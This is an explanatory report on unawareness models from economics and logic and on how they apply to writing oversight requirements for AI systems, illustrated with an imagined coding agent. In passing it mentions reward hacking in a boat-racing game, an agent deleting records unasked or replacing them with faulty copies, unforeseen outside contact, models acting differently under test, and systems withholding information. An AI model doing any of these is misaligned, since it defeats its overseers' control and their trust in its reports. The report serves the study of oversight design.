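# Unawareness and AI Oversight Contracts: Gaps of Conception and Gaps of Information

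## Two ways an oversight requirement can leave something out

In economics and logic, *unawareness* means lacking the idea of a possibility. Someone who wonders whether it will rain tomorrow is uncertain about rain, while someone who has never thought of rain is unaware of it. Logicians and economists have built formal models of unawareness since the late 1980s. These models are relevant to writing rules for other people, since a writer may leave out a rule either for lack of a fact or because the possibility never came to mind.

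Developers of artificial intelligence write many such rules. System prompts, test protocols, lists of actions that need human approval and purchase agreements with a model's supplier all set out what an AI system must do, must not do or must report. In this report, an *oversight contract* is any written set of such requirements, whether or not a court would treat it as a contract. The *principal*, usually the developer, sets the terms, and the *agent*, here the AI system or its supplier, acts under them.

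### From contracts to reward functions

Contract theory studies how a principal can get an agent to act on the principal's behalf when their interests differ. The ideal is a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* defines an *incomplete contract* as one that does not specify, in a form a court can enforce, every aspect of an exchange that affects the interests of the parties or of others. Much of the theory concerns how to deal with incompleteness. For example, a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do can specify who gets to decide, an idea that the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) credits to the economist Oliver Hart and his collaborators.

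Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this work to machine learning. In reinforcement learning, the role of the contract is played by a *reward function*, which the designer writes to assign a value to each action in each situation, and which the system learns to score well on. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets that earned points without finishing the race, which its designers had not anticipated. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conclude that AI researchers should study how to design good incomplete rewards, much as economists study good incomplete contracts.

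To support the parallel they collect the reasons economists give for incompleteness and look for a counterpart to each in reward design.

| Reason | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances not identified | The drafters fail to identify everything that affects the contract's value | The designers did not think of everything, and the system causes side effects |
| Cost of thinking and drafting | The drafters choose not to spend effort on finding and covering further cases | The designers choose not to identify or code for further cases |
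| Non-contractibility | Nobody can observe the circumstance, prove it to an enforcer or describe it unambiguously at reasonable cost | Nobody yet knows how to make a system learn the reward |
| Planned renegotiation | The parties expect to revise the terms when they know more | The designers expect to revise the reward |
| Completion by a third party | The parties expect a better-informed adjudicator to fill the gap | The designers expect an outside party to fill the gap |
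| Strategic behavior | A party with private information keeps quiet about a missing case | The designers withhold information from the learning system, or an advanced system withholds it from them |

Most of these reasons apply to a writer who is aware of the missing circumstance. An employer who leaves effort out of an employment contract because it is *unverifiable* (no court could establish how hard the employee worked) knows that effort matters. Drafters who skip the work of looking for further cases may suspect that such cases exist without knowing what they are. Only the failure to identify circumstances covers a writer who never thought of the possibility, and it covers other writers too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that designers "did not (and perhaps could not)" think of everything, and elsewhere that people may be unable to "predict or even imagine" all states of the world.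 Failing to predict something seems different from failing to imagine it, but they did not pursue the difference because it hardly mattered for their purposes.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield favor a remedy that works on both kinds of gap, which is one reason the distinction hardly mattered. They borrow an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then works in a room with a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. Courts, customs and the prospect of losing future work add an *implied term* to the mover's contract, even if the person who hired the mover never thought about vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need to draw on outside norms in this way. Agency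 law has a similar device. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's authority extends to what the agent can "reasonably understand" it to be, because a principal cannot state every constraint.

Implied terms rely heavily on the agent's judgment. Breaking the vase may be justified if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients. An oversight contract exists partly because the developer is unsure how far to trust that judgment, so leaving the agent to fill the gaps is less satisfactory here than it is with furniture movers.

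Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that strategic analysis applies even to quite ordinary AI systems. A system acts on its *stated* reward, so it is at odds with its designer wherever that reward differs from what the designer really wants. This is their reply to the objection that an AI system needs no incentives because its goal comes from its designer, whereas a human agent has interests of their own.

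### The analogy applied to language models

Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the analogy to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and most current AI agents. They define a contract as a pair (*a*, *r*). The action *a* is whatever the model does to produce an output, and the reward function *r* assigns a number *r*(*x*, *y*) to each pair of a prompt *x* and a response *y*. A complete contract would need the right action and the right reward for every possible pair, but there are far too many possible responses for that. They attribute some familiar failures to this incompleteness. A reward meant to encourage helpfulness can end up favoring long-winded answers, and users can write "jailbreak" prompts that draw out harmful responses where the reward was not specific enough. Parts of the analogy are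 strained, such as the idea that a model "implicitly" accepts or rejects a contract when a user types a prompt, but the central point about coverage doesn't depend on them.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, make the same diagnosis of systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper as mostly a conceptual framework, and formulates the relation between principal and agent as an optimization problem that a developer can solve.

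These writers usually explain problems between principal and agent in terms of information. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) puts information asymmetry first among the problems that AI agents share with human agents. Stańczak and colleagues, while presenting an objection to their own approach, describe incompleteness as "information asymmetries between the principal/agent". This description leaves out possibilities that nobody thought of.

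It seems safe to extend the argument from reward functions to requirements written in plain words, although the two differ. The reasons in the table mostly concern the limits of the people who write and enforce the terms, and a developer drafting a test protocol has those limits too.

### A developer and a coding agent

Suppose a developer is about to test a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. The agent must repair a billing program that reads from a database of customer records. The developer worries that the agent may delete records nobody asked it to delete (possibility *d*). The developer therefore writes requirements that forbid deletions outside the task, call for a log of every deletion and make the agent wait for approval before it deletes anything.

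The agent also has an internet connection so that it can download software packages. During the test, it could use the connection to contact a real outside party, for example by filing a support request with the payment company whose service the billing program uses. This possibility (*o*) has never occurred to the developer, and the requirements contain nothing about it.

The case is imaginary. No published paper appears to have applied unawareness models to AI oversight, so applying them to this developer means extrapolating from work about people.

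A *state* is a full description of one way the relevant facts might be. In the example, if only *d* and *o* matter, there are four states: the agent deletes records and contacts an outsider, only deletes records, only contacts an outsider, or does neither. An *event* is the set of states in which some statement is true, so the event that the agent deletes records contains two of the four. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely someone thinks an event is, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1.

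With these, the developer can reason about *d*. Suppose the developer gives *d* a probability of 0.05 and expects a wrongful deletion to require 200 hours of repair. The expected loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10 hours per test, so an approval step that takes two hours and reliably prevents the loss is worth having. If better information from trial runs lowered the probability to 0.005, the expected loss would fall to one hour and the developer would do better to drop the step.

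The coding agent's supplier may know things about *d* that the developer does not, such as how often the agent deleted things for earlier customers. Economists call this *hidden information*, or adverse selection. It is a fact about the agent, or about what the agent offers, that the principal cannot see, just as the used-car buyer in CORE Econ's example cannot see the quality of the car. The standard treatment is screening, in which the less informed side offers a menu of contracts and learns from the other side's choice. In an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), insurers offer lower premiums in exchange for higher deductibles.

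*Hidden action*, or moral hazard, is conduct that the principal cannot observe or cannot prove. For example, the coding agent might delete a record and replace it with a faulty copy. The standard treatment ties the agent's pay to outcomes that carry information about what the agent did. A principal may well face both problems at once. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) shows that the combined problem is computationally hard to solve, even approximately.

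These problems are hard, but they come with a list of possibilities. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the textbook model of hidden action, in which the agent has *n* possible actions, there are *m* possible outcomes, and action *i* leads to outcome *j* with probability *q*<sub>*ij*</sub>. The principal never sees which action the agent took, but knows the full table of actions, outcomes and probabilities, and needs to know it because the contract sets one payment for each outcome.

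Economists have loosened this somewhat. Dütting and colleagues report Carroll's result that when a principal knows only some of the agent's actions and wants the best worst-case guarantee, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of the proceeds. That principal allows for unknown actions and can still put a value on each outcome. The developer, by contrast, doesn't include *o* among the actions or the outcomes and doesn't suspect that anything is missing.

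### Lack of conception

The developer's ignorance about *d* is an *information gap*, meaning that the writer can describe the possibility but does not know whether it holds or how likely it is. The absence of *o* is a *conception gap*, meaning that the writer's description of the world does not include the possibility, so the writer cannot ask about it. The distinction comes from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, three economists who developed one of the main formal models of unawareness, in which each person reasons with a set of states only as rich as that person's vocabulary. *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (2005) opens with their sentence "Unawareness refers to lack of conception rather than to lack of information." They contrast this with the usual models of asymmetric information, where everyone conceives of the problem in the same way and may differ only in what they know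 about it.

The developer's description therefore has two states, *d* and not-*d*, instead of the full four. The developer has not considered *o* at all, so they have assigned it no probability, not even a low one, and do not calculate an expected loss from it. More data does not directly help. The test record may well contain a line for the outgoing support request, but a developer searching the record for deletions can miss it.

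Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, show how this can affect a contract. A buyer wants a quantum computer with one technical property and would not want one with a different property. If she understands both properties but does not know which one the machine has, an enforceable contract solves the problem by making the sale conditional on the machine having the right one. If she cannot articulate the difference between the properties, she cannot write that clause, however willing a court would be to enforce it. Halpern and Piermont conclude that contracts work only to the extent that the parties have common knowledge of the possible states. Their buyer is still better off than the developer, since she has heard of quantum computers and can suspect that she is missing something about them. Halpern and Piermont also remark that a buyer with no idea of quantum computers would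 never consider buying one. Ignorance does not protect the developer in this way, because the test goes ahead whether or not anyone has thought of *o*.

"Conception" may sound too strong for this case, since the developer knows what a support request and a payment company are. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes several meanings of "aware", including attending to something and having the concepts needed to conceive of it. Its example of inattention is Inspector Gregory in the Sherlock Holmes story, who has every concept he needs but does not consider that the dog did nothing in the night until Holmes points it out. The developer is more like Gregory than like someone who has never heard of computer networks, because a single question from a colleague would be enough to make the developer think of *o*. A developer with no notion that a model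 might behave differently when it detects a test would be closer to lacking a concept, and might need a good deal of explanation. Both count as conception gaps here because the developer's reasoning leaves out the possibility, but they may call for quite different repairs.

A conception gap may not differ in kind from an information gap. Perhaps being unaware of *o* amounts to treating it as having probability zero, in which case ordinary probability theory already covers it. Or perhaps the developer doesn't need a description of *o*. A well-known theorem in contract theory implies that, under certain conditions, parties who can foresee their possible gains and losses are no worse off for being unable to describe the events that cause them.

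The other question is whether the models describe gaps that actually occur in AI oversight. This is hard to test because a document doesn't show why a requirement is missing. A developer who never thought of outside contact would hand over the same document as one who considered it and judged it too unlikely to address.

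## Why ordinary models of knowledge have no room for an unconceived possibility

In the 1990s, economists proved that, under some natural-looking assumptions, their standard model of knowledge cannot describe the developer who never thought of outside contact. If it could, a conception gap might be just one more kind of information gap. Later writers have disputed how much the proof shows.

### The developer in the standard model

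Call the set of all states Ω. A *possibility correspondence*, *P*, assigns to each state ω the set *P*(ω) of states that a person considers possible when ω is the true one. The person knows an event *E* in ω if every state they consider possible belongs to *E*. The *knowledge operator*, *K*, turns an event into the set of states in which the person knows it:

*K*(*E*) = {ω : *P*(ω) ⊆ *E*}

Here ⊆ means "is contained in". *K*(*E*) is a set of states, so it is also an event, which the person can know or not know. The sign ¬ means "not", and placing it before a set gives the states outside that set. So ¬*K*(*E*) is the event that the person does not know *E*, and *K*¬*K*(*E*) is the event that they know they do not know it.

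In most applications *P* is *partitional*, which means it sorts the states into separate groups, and the person knows which group the true state is in but nothing finer. In the four-state coding example, suppose the developer reads a reliable log of deletions. The developer can then tell the two states with a deletion from the two without, but each group still contains one state with outside contact and one without. The developer therefore doesn't know the event *O*, that the agent contacted an outsider, in any state, so ¬*K*(*O*) is the whole of Ω. The developer always knows Ω, because *P*(ω) is always contained in Ω, so *K*¬*K*(*O*) is also the whole of Ω. This means that in every state the developer knows that they do not know *O*. The model thus seems to describe somebody who has asked about outside contact and lacks the answer, even though the developer never asked.

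Every partitional model of knowledge has a property called *negative introspection*: whenever people do not know something, they know that they do not know it. This leaves no room for a possibility they have not conceived of. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example that Oliver Hart took from planning his own home. Someone hires a builder without foreseeing that city regulations will prohibit a driveway where he wants one. We would naturally say that he does not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know about them.

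### Watson and the intruder

One repair is to let *P* be non-partitional, and several economists tried this around 1990. Dekel and colleagues test the idea on a Sherlock Holmes story that they adapt from the economist John Geanakoplos. A dog would bark at a human intruder, and a cat would howl at a canine one. In state *a* a human breaks in, in state *b* a dog does, and in state *c* nobody does. Holmes can infer *c* from the silence. Watson doesn't notice that the silence means anything, so in *c* he goes on considering all three states possible:

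*P*(*a*) = {*a*}, *P*(*b*) = {*b*}, *P*(*c*) = {*a*, *b*, *c*}

Watson knows that there was a human intruder only in *a*, so he does not know it in {*b*, *c*}. He knows that he does not know it only in *b*, where he learns from the cat's howling that the intruder was a dog. In *c*, he does not know {*a*} and does not know that he does not know it. Applying ¬*K* repeatedly to {*a*} gives {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*} alternately. Since *c* belongs to both, Watson lacks knowledge of {*a*} at every level in *c*, which looks like unawareness. Let *U*(*E*) be the set of states in which a person is unaware of *E*, and for this example let it contain the states where knowledge of *E* is missing at every level. Then *U*({*a*}) = {*c*}.

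But {*c*} is also the event that Watson is unaware of {*a*}, so we can ask whether he is aware of {*c*}. He never knows {*c*}, since in *c* he considers everything possible. So ¬*K*({*c*}) is Ω, and he always knows Ω. He therefore always knows that he does not know {*c*}, and this knowledge about {*c*} counts as awareness of it. In state *c*, then, Watson is unaware of the human intruder and aware of being unaware of the human intruder. Dekel and colleagues object that Watson would be aware of exactly which event he is overlooking. They do not object to someone suspecting that he is overlooking something.

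### The theorem

Another formula for *U* might avoid this result, so Dekel and colleagues allow any operator *U* that satisfies three axioms. In the table, ∩ means "and", and ∅ is the empty set, an event that holds in no state.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*) | Someone unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that they do not know it |
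| KU introspection | *KU*(*E*) = ∅ | Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of *E* in particular |
| AU introspection | *U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*) | Someone unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E* |

All three fit the developer. If outside contact has not occurred to the developer, neither has the thought "I have overlooked outside contact", which would end the unawareness. Plausibility requires care about what "unaware" means. Dekel and colleagues imagine a doctor who was unaware of AIDS fifty years before they wrote. They mean that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

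Any knowledge operator built from a possibility correspondence has two further properties, which concern knowledge alone. *Necessitation*, *K*(Ω) = Ω, means the person always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "the agent deletes records or it does not". *Monotonicity* means that if *E* ⊆ *F*, then *K*(*E*) ⊆ *K*(*F*), so someone who knows an event also knows whatever follows from it.

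The proof takes three lines.

1. *U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*), by AU introspection.
2. *UU*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*¬*KU*(*E*), by plausibility applied to the event *U*(*E*).
3. ¬*K*¬*KU*(*E*) = ¬*K*(Ω), because KU introspection makes *KU*(*E*) empty and so makes ¬*KU*(*E*) the whole of Ω.

Anyone who is unaware of something therefore does not know Ω. Under necessitation, everyone knows Ω in every state, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. Under monotonicity alone, a person may not know Ω, but anyone who knows any event also knows Ω, so a person who is unaware of something knows nothing. The developer could then be unaware of outside contact only if they also did not know that the agent writes software.

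Watson's case is typical in that it satisfies plausibility and KU introspection and fails only AU introspection. Dekel and colleagues report a result by the economist Tim van Zandt that implies the main conflict is between AU introspection and possibility correspondences.

Giving up both necessitation and monotonicity allows unawareness, but with a strange consequence. Dekel and colleagues' example again has three states, and in *c* the person knows {*a*, *c*} but does not know {*a*, *b*, *c*}. They also argue that someone who is aware of a statement should know that the statement implies itself. Adding this modest requirement, called *weak necessitation*, brings the problem back, because a person who is unaware of one event is then unaware of every event and knows nothing.

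### An earlier argument from symmetry

Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had already reached a similar impasse with a different argument. In 1993 they proposed a condition called symmetry, under which a person is aware of a statement exactly when they are aware of its negation. It is hard to see how anyone could have rain in mind but not its absence. Modica and Rustichini (1999) restate the argument in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*. They define awareness through knowledge, so that someone is aware of *E* if they know *E* or know that they do not know it. They assume that whatever people know is true, that people who know something know that they know it, and that people draw all logical consequences of what they know. Together with symmetry, these assumptions imply that everyone is aware of everything.

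This derivation is a reconstruction that uses only their assumptions. Nobody can know that they are unaware of *E*, because they would then know that they do not know *E*, which by definition makes them aware of it. Since this is true in every state, everybody knows that they do not know they are unaware of *E*. By definition, this makes everybody aware of the event "I am unaware of *E*" and, by symmetry, of its negation, "I am aware of *E*". Someone who is unaware of *E* cannot know that they are aware of *E*, because they are not. Since they are aware of the event "I am aware of *E*", they must then know that they do not know it. But anyone aware of *E* would know that they were, so this person can infer that they are unaware of *E*, which nobody can know.

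Dekel and colleagues think the symmetry assumption is a distraction, because their own proof does not need it. They also find the definition odd because it stops after two levels of ignorance. In state *c*, Watson does not know that somebody intruded and does not know that he does not know this, so the definition counts him as unaware of this event, but one level further up, the calculation does give him knowledge.

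Modica and Rustichini's remedy is to let people reason perfectly, but only within the statements they are aware of. A developer who knows that the agent deleted a record can ordinarily infer that it deleted a record or contacted an outsider, but not if the developer has never thought of outside contact. This exception is also a good reason to distrust monotonicity.

### One set of states with two jobs

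Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the set of states. In an ordinary model, the states are both the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and the person's own. These descriptions should differ when the person has overlooked a possibility. The statement that the agent contacts an outsider should be neither true nor false in the states the developer has in mind, because it should not appear in them.

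A model of knowledge is called "standard" if it makes two assumptions. *Real states* means that every state is a genuine way the world might be, in which each statement is either true or false. *Event sufficiency* means that whether a person knows or is aware of a fact depends only on the set of states in which the fact holds. For example, "the agent contacts an outsider or it does not" and "the agent deletes records or it does not" are both true in every state, so under event sufficiency a developer who is aware of one must be aware of the other. Yet the developer would agree at once to the statement about deletion and has never considered the one about outside contact.

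A model can represent unawareness if it gives up either assumption. Dekel and colleagues sketch one that drops the real-states assumption by adding *subjective* states, in which some statements have no truth value. It satisfies their three axioms and close counterparts of necessitation and monotonicity. They offer it only to show the limits of their negative result. The lattice model of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper develops the same idea much further.

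The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already proposed the other solution in 1988. As Schipper (2014) explains in *Unawareness*, they keep one set of states but attach to each state a list of the sentences that the person is aware of. A person explicitly knows a sentence if it is true in all the states they consider possible and is also on the list. The developer's list would contain sentences about deletion but none about outside contact. Schipper objects that the person is still left with a puzzling "implicit" knowledge of sentences that are not on the list, as if Isaac Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it. Logicians still use the approach. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), a person who lacks explicit knowledge of something explicitly knows that they lack it only if they are aware of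 that thing.

### Axioms that hold only where they need to

For years, most researchers considered it settled that standard models cannot represent unawareness. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, the source of the Inspector Gregory example in the previous section, Fritz and Lederman (2015) argue that the theorem does not establish this. The proof needs the three axioms to hold in every state of the model, and they see no reason to require that. Some states represent the situations the analyst wants to describe, while others are included only to record what the person cannot rule out.

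One of their models has four states. In state 1 the person cannot rule out any of the four, while in states 2, 3 and 4 they know the true state. Awareness is defined separately from knowledge. Each state has its own way of dividing the four states into groups, and the person is aware of an event if it does not split any group. In state 1 the groups are {1} and {2, 3, 4}. The event {2} splits the larger group, so the person is unaware of it. The person is aware of {2} in state 2 but not in states 3 and 4, so the event "the person is unaware of {2}" is {1, 3, 4}. This event splits {2, 3, 4} too, so in state 1 the person is also unaware of being unaware. In state 1, all three axioms hold and the person knows Ω.

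The model avoids the theorem because KU introspection fails in state 3. There the person knows that the true state is 3, and therefore knows the event {1, 3, 4}, that they are unaware of {2}. This would be absurd in a real person, but Fritz and Lederman accept it because the model is not meant to describe state 3. They add that Dekel and colleagues let ordinary logic fail in subjective states, and so have weak grounds for insisting that their own axioms hold in every state.

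This seems a good reply to the claim in Dekel and colleagues' title, but it means that states can no longer be read as possibilities the person has in mind. If state 1 represents the developer's real situation, the developer does not imagine state 3, and the model does not show the list of cases the developer works from. That is a real loss for anyone who wants to know which clauses the developer could have written.

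Fritz and Lederman also prove an impossibility result that needs its axioms to hold in only one state. Suppose that awareness is symmetric, so that anyone aware of an event is aware of its complement, and that anyone aware of "*E* and *F*" is aware of both *E* and *F*. Someone aware of an event *E* is then aware of Ω, because *E* is the same set of states as "*E* and Ω". By symmetry, they are also aware of the empty event. For any event *F*, the empty event is the same set as "the empty event and *F*", so they are aware of *F* too.

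Whether this matters depends on what "aware" means. The previous section gave two meanings, attending to something and having the concepts to conceive of it. Fritz and Lederman add a third, being able to process a sentence, for example to compute whether it is true. Processing concerns sentences, and someone who can process "*E* and *F*" can plausibly process each part, so standard models may well fail for this meaning. Attending and conceiving concern what sentences express, which in these models is just a set of states, and a set of states has no parts joined by "and". Neither "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" nor "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" is true in any state, so they express the same event. A person can conceive of that event through the concept of a sheep without having the concept of a black hole. Fritz and Lederman conclude that standard models can represent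 both inattention and missing concepts, the two forms a conception gap took in the developer's case.

They also doubt plausibility, at least when awareness means attention. Plausibility implies that people are aware of everything they know. Most people know that there are more than four stars, but few are attending to the number of stars at any given moment.

### Weakening plausibility

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, changes the states and one of the axioms. His states can be partial, leaving some matters open for more detailed states to settle. In a simplified version of the Watson story, a coarse state *m* leaves open whether the dog barked. It has two refinements, one in which the dog barked and one in which it did not. When the dog barks, Watson is aware of all three states. When it does not, he is aware only of *m*, so the distinction between barking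 and not barking is unavailable to him. So is the distinction between being aware and being unaware of it, and AU introspection therefore holds.

The proof relies on the half of plausibility that says someone unaware of *E* does not know that they do not know *E*, and this half fails. Suppose *E* is the event that Watson is unaware of the barking. Nobody can know that they themselves are unaware of a particular thing, so "Watson does not know *E*" is true in every state. That makes it the same set of states as Ω, which Watson knows, so he knows that he does not know *E* even if he is unaware of *E*. Holliday sees no paradox in this, because Watson need not think of Ω under that description. Similarly, a student can be aware of a number without being aware of every other number it could be calculated from. Holliday therefore keeps this half of plausibility only for events that can be known,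 and shows that unawareness can then coexist with the remaining axioms.

His argument also applies to the developer's knowledge of the following event: the agent contacts an outsider, and the developer has thought of outside contact but does not know that it happened. The developer can never know that this event occurred, because that would require knowing that the contact happened, which the event rules out. By the same reasoning as before, full plausibility implies that the developer cannot be unaware of the event. But a developer who has never thought of outside contact surely is unaware of it.

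Holliday also rejects Modica and Rustichini's definition, which the lattice model retains. He imagines an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable when it is actually hiding losses. The investor does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know, so the definition makes him unaware of the firm's profitability even though he is thinking about it. It would also make a developer unaware if they were wrongly certain that the approval step stops every deletion. That developer has made a mistake about a possibility they considered, and a model for oversight contracts should distinguish this from never having considered it.

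### Revising necessitation

Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, stays closer to the original model. Rathke supposes that a person in a state of lasting unawareness considers no states possible, so *P*(ω) is empty. Under the usual definition of knowledge, such a person would know everything, because every event contains the empty set. Rathke therefore adds to the definition the condition that *P*(ω) must not be empty. People then know Ω only outside the states of lasting unawareness, and the proof no longer leads to a contradiction.

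The revision helps very little. Rathke's operator is still monotonic, so the monotonicity half of the theorem still applies. In a state where *P*(ω) is empty, the person knows nothing and is unaware of every event. The developer, however, knows a good deal about deletions and has overlooked one thing, and the revised model has no state that fits this description and also satisfies AU introspection.

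A follow-up, *Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026), drops necessitation and assumes only monotonicity and that whatever people know is true. It follows that *K*¬*K*(Ω) = ∅. Anyone who knew ¬*K*(Ω) would not know Ω, because knowledge is true, but would also know Ω, by monotonicity. Rathke concludes that people cannot know whether they know everything, even after learning something new. A developer who hears about outside contact from a colleague learns that the old list was incomplete but still can't tell whether the new one is complete. Rathke's conclusion is sensible as a remark about developers, but it doesn't hold for unawareness in general. In Fritz and Lederman's four-state model, the person in state 1 knows that they are unaware of something, though there is no particular event that they know they are unaware of.

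### A difference in kind?

By itself, the theorem shows what one set of axioms rules out. Fritz and Lederman limit where the axioms hold, Holliday weakens one of them, and both approaches can then represent a person who has overlooked some things and knows others. Holliday's argument also casts doubt on the calculation about the developer and the deletion log. In that calculation, ¬*K*(*O*) was the whole of Ω, so the developer who "knew that they did not know" about outside contact knew only something trivial. Ordinary models may leave out whether the question ever occurred to the developer, rather than misdescribe the developer.

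The better evidence for a difference in kind is that each successful model adds something to *P* to record what the person has in mind, whether subjective states, a list of sentences, a grouping of states or a separate awareness correspondence. Rathke adds nothing of the sort and gets only total unawareness. Holliday also constructs two models in which a person knows and believes only the trivial event, but is aware of every event in one model and only of the trivial events in the other. In his framework, then, awareness cannot be defined in terms of knowledge and belief. A complete account of what the developer knows and believes about the coding agent could leave open whether the developer had ever thought of outside contact.

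## How the Heifetz-Meier-Schipper model represents a missing concept

A developer who has never thought of outside contact can still picture the coming test, but that picture doesn't include outside contact. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) represent such partial pictures by using several sets of states instead of one. The sets describe the same situation in richer or poorer vocabularies. The concepts a person has in mind determine which set they reason in, and what they know determines which states in that set they consider possible. The whole construction is called an *unawareness structure*.

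### Four state spaces

The coding example needs four sets of states, or *state spaces*.

| Space | States | Issues in its vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| *S*<sub>{*d*,*o*}</sub> | (*d*, *o*), (*d*, ¬*o*), (¬*d*, *o*), (¬*d*, ¬*o*) | Deletion and outside contact |
| *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub> | (*d*), (¬*d*) | Deletion |
| *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub> | (*o*), (¬*o*) | Outside contact |
| *S*<sub>∅</sub> | One blank state | Neither |

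These are nine separate states. The state (*d*) is a complete description for someone with no word for outside contact.

The spaces form a *lattice*, which means that any two of them have a poorest space that covers both vocabularies and a richest space whose vocabulary both of them cover. For *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub> and *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub>, these are *S*<sub>{*d*,*o*}</sub> and *S*<sub>∅</sub>. Neither *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub> nor *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub> is richer than the other, since each covers an issue that the other lacks.

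Heifetz and colleagues allow many kinds of lattice. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023) uses one space for every set of basic statements, as the table does. With *n* basic statements, this requires 2<sup>*n*</sup> spaces, and 3<sup>*n*</sup> states if each state records only which statements are true. Ten statements would need 1,024 spaces and 59,049 states, so the model is better suited to arguments about one or two issues than to a whole test protocol.

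A *projection* translates a state into a poorer vocabulary. It takes (*d*, *o*) to (*d*) in *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub>, to (*o*) in *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub> and to the blank state in *S*<sub>∅</sub>. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) describes this as "erasing" the facts that the poorer space cannot express. Every state in a poorer space must be the projection of at least one richer state, and erasing facts in any order must give the same result. Translation in the other direction is ambiguous, because (*d*) could stand for (*d*, *o*) or (*d*, ¬*o*). A developer who is unaware of *o* and imagines a test in which the agent deletes records does not notice that the description fits two different tests, one where *o* is true and one where it is false.

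### Events that some states cannot express

To form an event, Heifetz and colleagues start with a set of states *B* in one space, called the *base space*, and add every richer state that projects into *B*. They write the result as *B*↑. The event that the agent deletes records is

[*d*] = {(*d*)}↑ = {(*d*), (*d*, *o*), (*d*, ¬*o*)}.

Its negation starts with the remaining states of the base space and extends those in the same way:

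¬[*d*] = {(¬*d*)}↑ = {(¬*d*), (¬*d*, *o*), (¬*d*, ¬*o*)}.

The other three states, (*o*), (¬*o*) and the blank one, belong to neither event because they contain no statement about deletion.

Defining events this way distinguishes some statements that an ordinary model treats as the same. "The agent deletes records or it does not" is the event *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub>↑, which consists of the six states that mention deletion. "The agent contacts an outsider or it does not" is *S*<sub>{*o*}</sub>↑, a different set of six states. Someone can therefore know the first without knowing the second. Contradictions are true in no state, so without a special rule they would all be the same empty set. Heifetz and colleagues give each space its own empty event, so that a contradiction about deletion differs from one about outside contact.

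The meaning of "or" also changes in this model. The event "the agent deletes records or contacts an outsider" can be expressed only with both vocabularies, so its base space is *S*<sub>{*d*,*o*}</sub> and it contains only (*d*, *o*), (*d*, ¬*o*) and (¬*d*, *o*). Since (*d*) is not among them, [*d*] is not a subset of this event. Monotonicity can therefore hold without implying that a developer who knows about a deletion also knows "deletion or outside contact".

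### What the developer considers possible

The possibility correspondence, here written Π, can now lead from a state in one space to states in another. When ω is any of the four states in *S*<sub>{*d*,*o*}</sub>, the developer considers two poorer states possible:

Π(ω) = {(*d*), (¬*d*)}

Heifetz and colleagues require Π to satisfy several conditions. In the table, ω<sub>*S*</sub> is the projection of ω to a poorer space *S*.

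| Condition | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Confinedness | Π(ω) lies in a single space, no richer than the space of ω | A person reasons in one vocabulary at a time |
| Generalized reflexivity | ω belongs to Π(ω)↑ | Whatever a person knows is true |
| Stationarity | If ω′ is in Π(ω), then Π(ω′) = Π(ω) | People know what they know, and know what they do not know if they are aware of it |
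| Projections preserve ignorance | Π(ω)↑ ⊆ Π(ω<sub>*S*</sub>)↑ | A poorer description of the situation gives nobody extra knowledge or awareness |
| Projections preserve knowledge | If *S* is no richer than the space of Π(ω), projecting Π(ω) to *S* gives Π(ω<sub>*S*</sub>) | A poorer description takes away no knowledge that it can still express |

They list a sixth condition, that projections preserve awareness, but it follows from confinedness and the last condition in the table.

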